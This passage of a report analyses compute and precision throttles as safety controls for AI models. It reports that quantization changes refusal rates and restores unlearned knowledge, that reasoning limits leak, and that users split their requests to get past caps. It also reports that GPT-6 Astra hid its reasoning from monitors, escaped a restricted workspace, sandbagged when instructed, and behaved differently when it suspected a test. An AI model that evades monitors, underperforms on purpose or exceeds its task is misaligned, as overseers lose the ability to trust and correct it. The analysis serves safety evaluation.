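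Two models changed in opposite directions at 4-bit precision. With a forced start, 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful content in 24.2% of replies, up from 18.0%. With a free start, 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of requests, down from 45.0%. Llama also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at spotting harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

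Kaya used 8-bit copies to measure how much the labels change for no important reason. In the forced start, these copies changed the judge's label on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall rate moved by at most 1.2 points. A study that counted changed answers would have mistaken these changes for a real effect.

The main experiment replaced the real rounding error with other errors of the same size. The four invented weights show how. Their 4-bit errors are 0, −0.03, +0.03 and −0.04, and the output in question is the one for the input (0, 1, −1, 1), which was 0.30 before rounding:

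| Error added to the weights | Output |
|---|---|
| Real: 0, −0.03, +0.03, −0.04 | 0.20 |
| Mirror image: 0, +0.03, −0.03, +0.04 | 0.40 |
| One shuffle: −0.04, 0, −0.03, +0.03 | 0.36 |
| Another shuffle: +0.03, −0.04, 0, −0.03 | 0.23 |

If a model's refusals weakened under any disturbance of this size, all four errors would push it the same way. If the pattern matters, the mirror image should reverse the effect and the shuffles should scatter. Kaya built one mirror image, three shuffles and three versions with random noise for each of the two models that had changed. The table shows the change in harmful compliance in points:

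| Error | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of six shuffled or random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |

The effect also grew almost in proportion to the error. Half of the real error lowered Llama's compliance by 5.8 points while barely changing its predictions of ordinary text. Proportional effects follow from the arithmetic in a single layer, but a whole model is not linear, so the near-proportional effect is good evidence that the particular pattern of errors caused the change.

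The experiment therefore separates the effect of the real rounding error from a general weakness to disturbance, but it doesn't show that quantization weakens refusals more than a random error would. The six random errors changed Llama's compliance by −7.3, −6.0, −1.0, +0.3, +0.8 and +6.5 points. Their standard deviation is about 5 points, and the real error's effect is less than two standard deviations from their average. Kaya's confidence intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for the small number of random errors. The real error could be an unlucky draw, or a lucky one in Llama's case.

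Whether the error from lower precision is random makes little difference to an operator. Random errors average out over many quantized copies, but a company that deploys a single 4-bit copy serves every user the same error.

The sizes of these effects are less certain than their direction. When Kaya labelled 400 pairs of forced-start replies by hand across the three models, the estimated rise for Qwen2.5-3B was 19.4 points instead of 6.2, with an interval from 6 to 33. Many replies hit the 128-token limit just after they began to comply. Kaya marked these as harmful, but the judge tended to mark them as safe.

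### Why the results point in different directions

Studies disagree even about the same model, as we would expect if different rounding errors affect refusals differently. In Kadadekar's tests, AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-3B refused over 20 points less often than the original. In Kaya's free-start test, the AWQ copy of that model showed no significant change and the GPTQ copy complied 5.2 points less. Kaya made the copies with different software from Kadadekar's, so they contain different errors. The studies also used different prompts, with blunt requests in Kadadekar's and disguised ones in Kaya's.

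In earlier results, rounding to 4 bits sharply reduced safe answers in the models Balaji and colleagues tested but made Qwen1.5-MoE comply less in Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues' comparison.

The choice of test can also reverse the finding. Qwen2.5-3B's behavior changed only when the software forced a strongly compliant opening, while Llama-3.2-3B's changed only when the model wrote its own opening. Refusals that the model only narrowly chose are probably the first to change, as with missing experts, and the number of such refusals varies between prompt sets.

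In Kaya's study, no 8-bit copy showed a significant change in any rate after correction for multiple tests, and Q4_K_M barely changed refusal rates in either Kaya's study or Kadadekar's. Larger models may also tolerate lower precision better. *QuantiBias* (2026) reduced Qwen3.6-27B from 16 bits per weight to 1.13, and the model still refused 98% of openly harmful requests, while its score on a version of MMLU fell from 95.2% to 87.7%. But this result comes from one model, and the requests were not disguised. The model's open-ended writing also became more biased before its general ability fell.

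These studies mostly test separate copies, whereas a throttle changes the precision of a running model. The rounding works the same way, but the error differs at each precision a server offers, so an operator would have to test refusals at every setting, using the same software that serves customers. Someone can also prepare a model to behave well at full precision and badly once quantized.

### Knowledge that comes back

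Lowering a model's numerical precision can restore dangerous knowledge that developers tried to remove through unlearning, which is further training meant to erase particular knowledge. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that rounding a model's weights to 4 bits brought back much of the erased knowledge.

They attribute this to the small size of the changes. Unlearning has to leave the rest of the model intact, so developers adjust the weights in small steps, with a learning rate of about 0.00001 or less. Ordinary training of Llama 3 8B used a peak rate 30 times higher. Suppose unlearning moves the example weight from 0.33 to 0.31. At 4 bits, both values round to 0.3, so the change disappears. At 8 bits, they round to 0.33125 and 0.3125, so most of the change remains. When rounding cancels most of the changes, the 4-bit copy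 of the unlearned model is nearly the same as a 4-bit copy of the original.

A few changes survive because some weights are already so close to a boundary that a small change moves them across it. *QUAIL* (2026) therefore describes the loss of small changes as probabilistic.

Zhang and colleagues took models trained on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels and tried to make them forget part of that text. With unlearning methods that also protected the model's other knowledge, the models kept an average of 21% of what they should have forgotten, and this rose to 83% when they were quantized to 4 bits. Quantizing to 8 bits changed little. The quantization methods AWQ and GPTQ were no better than simple rounding at keeping the text forgotten.

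In one case the figure rose from 13% to 89%. The 89% is relative to a 4-bit copy of the original model, and that copy had itself lost some of the text. Relative to the full-precision original, the model had recovered about 76% of what it was supposed to have forgotten.

Later methods have largely fixed the problem, at least on these tests. Zhang and colleagues made larger changes to fewer parts of the network. For one method on the novels, this cut the score for reciting the text after 4-bit rounding from 75.6 to 16.4, but it also lowered the score on related knowledge that the model was supposed to keep from 51.3 to 35.5. Other approaches include:

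- *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) trains a small set of added weights.
- *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) concentrates the changes in selected layers, so that more of them are large enough to survive rounding.
- *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) looks for weights whose neighbours have also forgotten the text, so that a small rounding error does no harm.

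The fixes are not always complete. After unlearning with the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit rounding raised the score on questions about the forgotten news articles from about 19 to 29, though it recovered no forgotten material from the novels.

An operator who relies on unlearning should therefore be careful with a precision throttle. A server that drops from 16 bits to 8 when it is busy, as NestedFP does, would probably be safe, but one that can drop to 4 bits might restore the unlearned knowledge for anyone who sends a query at a busy time.

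The same mechanism may explain the oddest row in Prosvirnin and colleagues' table, where the model edited to remove its refusals recognised danger better at 4 bits. Rounding may have erased part of the edit. The model also gave slightly fewer harmful answers, but it still refused nothing, so the drop could just mean that its answers got worse. Rounding might also erase safety training. If that were the main effect, though, 4-bit copies should consistently refuse less, and Kaya's Llama copy refused more.

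### Hazardous knowledge at each precision

To measure selectivity directly, someone would test an ordinary model on hazardous and general knowledge at several precisions. Published results of this kind are hard to find. The closest are in *KUDA* (2026), which tested models after unlearning. The table shows scores on WMDP-Bio, where guessing gives 25%, and on MMLU:

| Model after unlearning | WMDP-Bio, 16 → 8 → 4 bits | MMLU, 16 → 8 → 4 bits |
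|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 29.9% → 29.9% → 29.3% | 57.1% → 57.1% → 54.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.2% → 29.4% → 25.5% | 60.6% → 59.6% → 52.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.4% → 27.6% → 26.7% | 68.9% → 69.1% → 65.1% |

Lower precision did not bring back the hazardous knowledge, which is a good sign for this unlearning method. But the WMDP-Bio scores were already so close to chance that they could hardly fall further, so the table can't show how lower precision would affect a model that hasn't undergone unlearning.

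Zhang and colleagues quantized intact models, but tested only harmless knowledge. On the news articles, 4-bit rounding lowered the score on the text to be forgotten by 15% and the score on the text to be kept by 13%, a ratio of 1.2. The benchmark's designers had split the articles at random, so a throttle that doesn't distinguish between subjects should give a ratio near 1. On the novels, the ratio was 1.6 at 4 bits and about 13 at 8 bits. The 8-bit ratio is so high only because the score on the text to be kept fell by less than 2%.

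Lower precision would probably affect a model's knowledge of dangerous biology about as much as its knowledge of other biology, because the rounding procedure doesn't target either. A drop of two or three points in a multiple-choice score leaves nearly all of the knowledge in place. Lower precision can also make a selective method less selective. In *KUDA*, unlearning alone cut Qwen3-8B's WMDP-Bio score from 74.2% to 28.4% and its MMLU score from 73.0% to 68.9%, a selectivity (the ratio of the two drops) of about 11. Rounding the unlearned model to 4 bits reduced this to about 6, because the MMLU score fell by another 3.8 points and the WMDP-Bio score by only 1.7.

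## Whether a setting holds: ignored limits, leaking modes and repeated attempts

The comparisons so far mostly assume that a model with a 1,000-token reasoning limit reasons for at most 1,000 tokens and that a model with thinking off doesn't reason. Both assumptions are often wrong. Even when a setting works as intended on a single request, it can do little to restrict a user who sends ten.

### Asking for a limit and enforcing one

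The simplest way to limit reasoning is to write the limit into the prompt. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports what happened when two Qwen3 models got such requests with grade-school maths problems. The table shows the average number of thinking tokens they used:

| Tokens requested | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | 397 |
| 512 | 667 | 479 |
| 1,024 | 735 | 565 |

Both models tended towards a reasoning length that suited the problems. Quadrupling the requested length made Qwen3-8B's reasoning only 70% longer, and at the shortest requested length it ran over on 82.5% of problems. Its accuracy stayed between 89% and 92%, so requesting a length did not work as a throttle.

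A token limit enforced by the decoder did stop the same model. With thinking on and 256 tokens for the whole response, every response ran out of tokens, and accuracy was 8.4%. With thinking off, accuracy depended on whether the response fit within the limit, rising from 4.9% at 128 tokens to 51.6% at 256 and 92.0% at 512. These low scores exaggerate the loss of ability, because a response cut off partway through correct reasoning counts as wrong.

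The same enforced limit constrains some models more than others. Zeng and colleagues imposed limits from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens on six models that normally averaged between 4,844 and 18,099 tokens per answer. Accuracy fell at very different rates. Models that normally wrote less tended to lose less accuracy, and normal answer length was a better predictor of the loss than accuracy without a limit.

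Developers can also train a model to keep to a requested length. *CODA* (2026) describes one such method, L1, which asks for between 128 and 10,000 tokens during training and uses this reward:

Reward = score for the answer − 0.0003 × (tokens above or below the request)

Missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the score by 0.3. If a correct answer scores 1, overrunning by 1,000 tokens still increases the model's expected score whenever it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 30 percentage points. The training therefore discourages extra length but doesn't prevent it. The target is also set in the prompt, so a user can change it.

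A number in a request's settings looks firmer than one in the prompt, but the software may not enforce it either. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, sent 12,350 requests about short management decisions through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Each request to a reasoning model set a ceiling on thinking tokens. These are the averages the models used:

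| Ceiling | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3, thinking version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Claude never exceeded its ceiling, but it used so few tokens that the higher ceilings weren't tested. OpenAI's models accept only an effort level, so OpenRouter converts the token ceiling into one, and three different ceilings produced almost the same amount of thinking. Thinking can't be switched off in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which exceeded the 1,024-token ceiling in 79% and 52% of calls, respectively. The fault may lie with the companies that host these two models rather than the models themselves. Either way, an operator who trusted the setting would have been wrong about half of the models in the table, and could have found this out only by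 counting the tokens used.

### Reasoning that doesn't stop

Some models overrun because they never finish thinking. When JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, compared its own model with others, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B never ended their reasoning on a noticeable share of prompts (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026, *Mellum 2 Technical Report*). The team had to cut every thinking model off at 32,000 tokens. They suspect that the smallest Qwen models had too little reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs), since larger ones stop much more reliably.

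Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, tested seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each response 32,000 tokens and counted how often a model used them all without starting its answer. This happened in more than half of the responses on several combinations of model and test. It was much less common in the larger Qwen models than in the smallest.

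In 94% of these overruns, the text got stuck in a loop. The researchers counted a loop only if the repeated stretch covered at least 2,000 characters and three full cycles. The software always selected the most likely next token, which may have made loops more common. Oladri and colleagues cite earlier work in which models distilled from a larger model looped far more than the larger model did.

A loop uses a lot of computation without making the model any more dangerous. When Twist and colleagues forced models to stop reasoning and answer, some of the models most prone to overrunning solved more programming tasks. Instructions in the prompt worked less consistently and sometimes reduced accuracy. A reasoning cap may therefore raise Q(g), the usefulness of the model's help, for a model that loops, so an operator can't assume that less computation always means less ability.

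### Reasoning that moves into the answer

Turning thinking off closes the region where the model normally reasons, but the model can still reason in its answer. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* reports how Qwen3-8B performed in each mode:

| Test | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 63%, 11,395 tokens | 24%, 4,062 tokens |
| MATH500 (mixed mathematics) | 93%, 4,384 tokens | 83%, 958 tokens |
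| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 59%, 7,451 tokens | 48%, 1,365 tokens |

Turning thinking off cut the model's score by 62% on the competition problems but only 11% on MATH500. The model still wrote about 4,000 tokens per competition problem, including second thoughts that began with words such as "wait". Another model, used as a judge, found reasoning in 92% to 100% of the answers that three Qwen3 models gave with thinking off.

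To measure how much this reasoning helps, the researchers trained two models from the same base. One learned only from direct answers, and it scored 53.1% on MATH500 with 430 tokens per answer. The other learned from a mixture of direct answers and long reasoning. With thinking off, it scored 77.4% with 2,971 tokens per answer. Some of the 24-point gap may come from skills the second model learned from the reasoning examples, but its answers were also nearly seven times as long. Turning thinking off therefore leaves the second model well above the level of a model trained only on direct answers.

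The researchers reduced the leak by training on more examples, using a larger share of direct answers, and starting with a phase devoted to reasoning alone. With thinking off, the average MATH500 answer fell from 1,085 tokens to 585, and occurrences of words such as "wait" fell from 5,917 to 522 across the whole test.

*Path-Lock Expert* tries to separate the thinking and direct-answer modes in the model's structure. Each layer of a language model contains a large block of weights that processes each token separately. The researchers made two copies of this block, one for each mode, and shared the rest of the layer between them. A control word in the prompt selects one set of copies for the whole response. During training, examples of reasoning never change the direct-answer copies.

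They compared this design with ordinary training on the same data, starting from a version of Qwen3-4B. These are the results on AIME24:

| | Ordinary training | Separate copies |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, thinking on | 61.3% | 60.0% |
| Accuracy, thinking off | 35.3% | 44.7% |
| Tokens per answer, thinking off | 8,665 | 4,101 |
| Words such as "wait" per answer, thinking off | 6.01 | 0.35 |

The separation is cleaner, but the result is worse for safety, because turning thinking off removed only 26% of the separated model's score, compared with 42% of the ordinary model's. The researchers got the short, accurate direct mode they wanted, but a throttle needs that mode to be weak. An answer of 4,101 tokens also leaves room for a lot of reasoning, whether or not it contains the word "wait".

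Kojic and colleagues saw this kind of leak develop while using reinforcement learning to improve a version of their model that was supposed to answer directly. The reward depended on getting the right answer, and the model began to reason at length in its replies, outside any thinking region. They then reduced the reward for correct answers that contained many words such as "wait" and "hmm". By the end of training, maths responses averaged 0.6 of these words, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. A penalty on particular words could also teach a model to reason without them, so the count alone doesn't show how much reasoning remained.

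### How much a model can do without writing

A toggle that removed all written reasoning would leave the model with only the computation inside its layers. The model's ability in that state limits how much capability a toggle could remove. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to get six models to answer yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions without written reasoning. A GPT-5.5 judge checked the text before each final answer for any step of inference, and its labels matched human annotators' labels 98.8% of the time.

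With thinking off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash included at least one visible reasoning step in 99.9% of its open-ended answers. Even a single line of arithmetic counted, so this figure measures how often visible reasoning appeared, not how much there was. Models reasoned least on yes-or-no questions and most on open-ended ones. The leak is therefore worst on the kind of question a person would ask to get instructions for something dangerous.

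Lei and colleagues then told the models more strictly to give only the answer. On open-ended tasks, the share of responses with nothing but an answer rose from almost zero to about 40%, and accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. Most responses still contained other text, so accuracy would probably fall further if none did. On yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, accuracy hardly changed. Evaluators often measure hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice tests such as WMDP, so they could easily conclude that a toggle does nothing when it actually weakens longer answers.

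*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports a much larger effect on a counting task. It compares 90 pairs, each made up of the same model with reasoning on and off. Some models in one family could handle 10 to 15 items silently and 70 to 85 with written reasoning. With reasoning on, another model used up its whole token budget on every list longer than 40 items. Counting needs a running total, which a model has to hold internally if it can't write it down. Turning reasoning off might similarly reduce performance on a dangerous task with many dependent steps, but it should not affect a model's ability to recall a fact in one step.

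Combining two throttles can also restore an ability that one of them seemed to remove. *The Coupling Tax* gives accuracy on grade-school maths when thinking and answer share a limit of 512 tokens:

| Model size (parameters) | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 56.9% | 93.1% |
| 9 billion | 15.5% | 93.2% |
| 27 billion | 18.4% | 95.5% |

An operator who tested the limit only with thinking on would conclude that it had severely weakened the largest model, but a user who could switch thinking off would regain nearly all of the ability without exceeding the limit. A limit's effect therefore has to be judged by how the model performs in whichever mode works best under it.

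### Evasion, or another way to compute

These results show models doing the same computation in another place, such as the answer, along with some malfunctions. They don't show models evading a limit on purpose, which would require a model to work out that the limit is there and act to get around it.

These failures can all be explained without assuming that the models planned to defeat a throttle. The Qwen3 models that overran a request for 256 tokens also stopped well short of a request for 1,024, whereas a model trying to get more computation would have used the larger allowance. The endless reasoning was nearly always a loop, which achieves nothing, and was most common in small models. Reasoning appeared in JetBrains' direct answers because the training rewarded correct answers and longer reasoning produced more of them.

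But none of these experiments was designed to catch deliberate evasion, and most used small open models. A better test would keep the limit the same and vary what the model knows about it. If a capable agent moved more of its reasoning elsewhere after learning that the limit existed for safety, that would be a reason to suspect deliberate evasion.

The remedy depends on whether the model is evading limits on purpose. If it merely has another place to reason, the operator can limit everything it writes, including answers, notes and instructions to other software. This also restricts honest users, because their answers need tokens too, and a long computer program may need thousands. A throttle inside the layers, such as fewer experts or a lower rank, applies to every token wherever the model writes it. However, Rauba and colleagues left open whether a determined user could recover an ability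 that a lower rank suppressed. If the model were evading limits on purpose, the operator would also have to expect it to look for gaps in any new rule.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

A user can make up for a limit on each request by sending more requests, but only if each limited request still has some chance of success. The same is true of repeated jailbreak attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

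McFadyen and colleagues examined this trade by reanalysing their long attempts. They held the total number of tokens fixed and compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long, counting a task as solved if any attempt solved it. The middle columns of the table show success rates at the largest total they tested. The last column shows the total at which ten short attempts overtook one long one:

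| Tasks | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total at which ten became better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard medical conversations | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Expert academic questions | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 tokens |
| Work at a computer's command line | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million tokens |
| Advanced mathematics | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
| Changes to real software | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million tokens |

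Dividing the last column by ten gives the size of each short attempt at the crossover, which is about 22,000 tokens for the academic questions. Capping each request at that level would barely limit a user willing to send ten, because together they would do as well as one attempt of 219,000 tokens. For changes to software, the crossover is at 2.3 to 3 million tokens per attempt. A cap of one million tokens would work much better there, since ten attempts of that size would still do worse than one attempt of 10 million.

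The figures for ten attempts apply only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded, which is easier for an exploit than for advice about growing a virus. Repeated attempts should therefore help less with biology than the table's medical row suggests. That row also counts any answer above the median score as a success, which is easy to achieve at least once in ten tries.

Splitting the work helped newer models less on all five sets of tasks. On the mathematics problems, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, though there were only twelve problems. If this trend continues, it will become harder to get around a per-request cap by sending more requests, even as models become able to do more within each capped request.

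The reanalysis left out hacking, where an operator would most want the answer. The simulated corporate break-in seems clearly to be a task that can't be split across attempts, since no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens, each starting from scratch, would probably all have failed.

Each attempt can build on earlier ones, though. One set-up in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) divides a budget of about 128,000 tokens into eight attempts of 16,384 tokens each and passes progress between them in a summary of up to 2,048 tokens. When one small model couldn't write usable summaries, another small model wrote them. McFadyen and colleagues' long attempts were also chains of shorter calls linked by summaries.

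Progress on real tasks can also carry over without a summary. Edited files stay on the computer, and a stolen password still works in the next session. A cap on each request therefore protects best against long tasks whose progress is hard to carry over. It protects less against a network break-in, which is a long task, because much of the progress carries over.

### Limits on the account

An account-level limit counts all of a user's tokens over a day or a month, so users can't get around it by summarizing their work and continuing in a new request. Unlike limits on individual requests, it can delay an attack and give the company a single record linking all the requests involved. If the break-in needs at least 30 million tokens and an account gets 5 million a day, the attack takes at least six days from one account.

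The operator should base such a limit on what a user could achieve by splitting the total across attempts in the best way. On the academic questions, a user with 5 million tokens would reach 41.7% in one long attempt but 60.6% in ten short ones, so a limit based on the curve for single attempts would be too generous.

Account limits have the same selectivity problem as token caps. The 5-million-token allowance that delays the break-in would also interrupt a large programming job, which can use more than that in a single attempt. The limit also applies per account, so someone with six accounts could finish the break-in in a day. To prevent this, the operator would need to check customers' identities or detect coordinated accounts. Short dangerous answers would still get through, as with any token cap.

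### Who can undo the setting

All of these limits work only if the operator controls the setting, but in many products the user does. For example, *Path-Lock Expert* has a fixed structure with separate copies, but a word in the user's prompt chooses between them. To use the design as a safety control, an operator would have to take that choice away from the user by ignoring any such word in the prompt. The same goes for effort levels and thinking toggles that customers can set with each request.

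A user can also go to another provider. Kraishan sent the same setting to models from four families through one service, and the amount of thinking they returned depended on the family. If one company throttles a model and another serves an equally capable one without a limit, the throttle drives customers away from the first company and does little to stop an attacker.

When a model's weights are open, no operator's setting is binding, because whoever holds the weights decides how long the model thinks, how many experts process each token and how precisely it calculates. They can also change any cautious defaults the developer set. Twist and colleagues, for example, downloaded seven reasoning models, ran them on a single data-centre chip and chose every limit themselves. Kojic and colleagues released both the direct and the thinking versions of Mellum 2 for anyone to use.

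Open models limit what a throttle on a closed model can achieve. Suppose the unthrottled closed model would succeed at a dangerous task 60% of the time, and the best open model succeeds 30% of the time. Throttling the closed model to 30% lowers an attacker's chance of success. Throttling it further to 10% doesn't lower that chance any more, because the attacker can switch to the open model, but every cut makes the closed model less useful to honest customers. As open models improve, the useful range of the throttle shrinks.

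## How developers and regulators treat these settings

Developers offer effort and thinking settings so that customers can trade quality for speed and cost. They restrict dangerous help mostly in other ways, by limiting who can use a model, sending suspicious requests to a weaker one, or leaving dangerous material out of training. Company safety frameworks and the EU's code of practice call for testing a model near its full strength, so a low default that customers can raise shouldn't make a model look safer.

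### Settings sold as a choice of price

Two Anthropic system cards describe an effort setting without giving it a safety purpose. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes the setting as a way to move along a "frontier of cost/intelligence". Users could lower it when a cheaper answer was good enough, and could also turn extended thinking on or off. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists four effort levels, with high as the default, and suggests that developers experiment to find the right mix of cost, speed and intelligence.

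Newer models are more likely to have reasoning always on. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 always reason, at one of five effort levels. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* notes that the model's interface rejects any request that sets the effort to "none". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company has no plans to offer GPT-6 Astra without reasoning. The same passage says that such a mode would leave monitors less to read, though OpenAI doesn't explicitly give that as the reason.

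### Which settings get tested

Anthropic tested the best-performing snapshots (copies saved during training) of Opus 4.5 with extended thinking both on and off. It also tested "helpful-only" snapshots, which were not trained to refuse requests. Its final assessment considered every snapshot's scores, and many of the dangerous-capability results come from whichever snapshot scored highest.

OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra could break into well-defended software without human guidance. Experts ran it at an even higher setting, "Ultra" effort, with up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours it had taken control of a web browser, but that copy turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. The rating applies to the model as a whole, including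 when customers use it only at low effort.

OpenAI also makes sure that refusals don't hide dangerous knowledge. On 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical obstacles to making a biological weapon, Astra scored 63.3%, compared with 80% for experts. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, Astra's score rose to 90.0%. A test at low effort could hide ability in the same way, and the result would be harder to correct, because evaluators can't tell from a wrong answer what the model could have done with more computation.

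Even the highest published scores can understate what a model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) calls its capability results a lower bound, because longer runs or different supporting software might improve them. On one AI research task, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 did over twice as well with experimental supporting software as with Anthropic's standard software.

Developers have sometimes left the strongest setting untested. In 2025, OpenAI did not repeat its safety tests for GPT-5's "pro" setting, which uses extra computation in parallel, because it considered the results for ordinary thinking a strong proxy. That may have been reasonable for refusals, but McFadyen and colleagues' results on repeated attempts suggest that the proxy could understate the model's ability.

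A model doesn't always perform best at its highest effort setting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 originally said that Fable did best at max effort on Vending-Bench, a test of running a simulated business. Two days later, Anthropic corrected this to high effort, a lower setting. An evaluator who wants a model's best performance therefore has to try several settings.

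Maximum effort is a sensible setting for measuring a model's ability, but it can make tests of the model's conduct harder to interpret. OpenAI reports several conduct tests at maximum effort. In one, a model given a hard hacking task can cheat by attacking a server outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the server in 55.4% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. But Astra may behave better when it identifies a task as a possible test, and remarks to that effect appear more often in its output at higher effort. Apollo Research, which ran its own tests of Astra, found such remarks in 41.1% of samples at "xhigh" effort and 50.6% at max. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

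### What remains at low effort

Safety results for a frontier model at several effort settings are rare, and one of the clearest is evidence against using effort as a safety control. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards taking control. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score even at the lowest effort OpenAI tested.

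The scoring makes a perfect result easier, because it credits a flaw in full if any of five attempts takes control. OpenAI also suspects that Astra remembered some of the flaws from its training. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that. The result therefore doesn't show that Astra would be just as good at finding new flaws at low effort. But a remembered exploit still works on any unpatched computer, and low effort evidently did little to stop Astra from remembering.

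Newer models also keep more of their ability when written reasoning is turned off completely. AISI tested models on competition mathematics problems that they had to answer immediately. At a 50% success rate, GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 3.6 minutes and Astra's was 30.9 minutes. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems before, which would inflate its figure. If most of the increase is real, turning off reasoning would severely limit the older model on these problems but leave the newer one able to solve many of them.

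Differences between models can also be larger than differences between settings. Digital Applied (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding on FrontierCode, a programming test: "Even at medium effort, Fable 5 outperforms every other model at any effort level." An operator who lowered Fable 5 to medium effort would still be offering the strongest model in that comparison.

### Less reasoning for a monitor to read

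Developers use automated monitors to read a model's reasoning for signs that it is about to cheat or break a rule. OpenAI found with GPT-5.4 that these monitors generally work better when the reasoning is longer. Shortening the reasoning therefore makes the model less capable but also gives the monitors less evidence, and neither the selectivity ratio nor the expected-harm formula includes this second effect.

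At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra wrote much less reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, and sometimes almost none. A monitor that could read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol in nearly every test. In several tests, the gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared longer stretches of reasoning.

In another experiment, OpenAI told Astra to secretly escape from a restricted workspace and disable a monitoring program while working on an ordinary coding task. Astra got past the reasoning monitor more often at low effort. It was more likely to mention the secret task when it could reason for longer.

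A monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught every successful escape. Deliberate mistakes are harder to detect from actions because a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model knew the right one, so the reasoning is usually the only evidence. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge, the first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring caught almost none of the deliberate mistakes.

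In most of these tests OpenAI had instructed the model to hide something, so they show what Astra can do more than what it tends to do. But in one test, OpenAI asked Astra to attack a planted server and told it only that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra then wrote much less reasoning without being asked to, and in some successful attacks it wrote none, even at the highest effort settings. A high effort setting therefore doesn't guarantee any reasoning to inspect. This behavior looks more like deliberate evasion than anything the small open models did when they overran their limits.

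### How developers restrict dangerous help

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 is open to everyone and has classifiers that screen requests about cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions but is available to a smaller group of users. *Behold Mythos!* lists the same five effort levels for both, so the public version can use as much computation as Mythos. Anthropic kept this arrangement when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

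OpenAI's Daybreak is a similar scheme for security work. GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a working demonstration of an exploit with ordinary access, and 92% with the Daybreak Blue tier. For simulated attacks that test an organisation's defences, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. The model's ability is presumably the same in both tiers, so nearly all of the difference comes from what the safeguards allow. No effort setting discussed here changes a dangerous ability by nearly as much, and none can make the model more helpful to a verified defender than to a stranger.

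When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, the system sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of interactions, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*.

Switching from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 is a kind of throttle, because the user gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal. On the hardest FrontierCode problems, Fable 5 scored 29.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%, so the switch removes more than half of the score. Lowering Fable 5 to medium effort would remove less, since it would still beat Opus 4.8. These are programming scores, and the gap between the two models might be larger or smaller on hacking or biology. The approach also depends on how accurate the classifiers are. Anthropic later changed Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce false positives substantially, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*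 page.

Anthropic also tried weakening the model's answers without telling the user. The first version of the Fable 5 *System Card* described measures that "limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests to help build advanced language models, such as designing the systems that train them. Unlike the safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, these measures would not be visible to the user. In an update two days after publication, Anthropic said it had changed how they behave.

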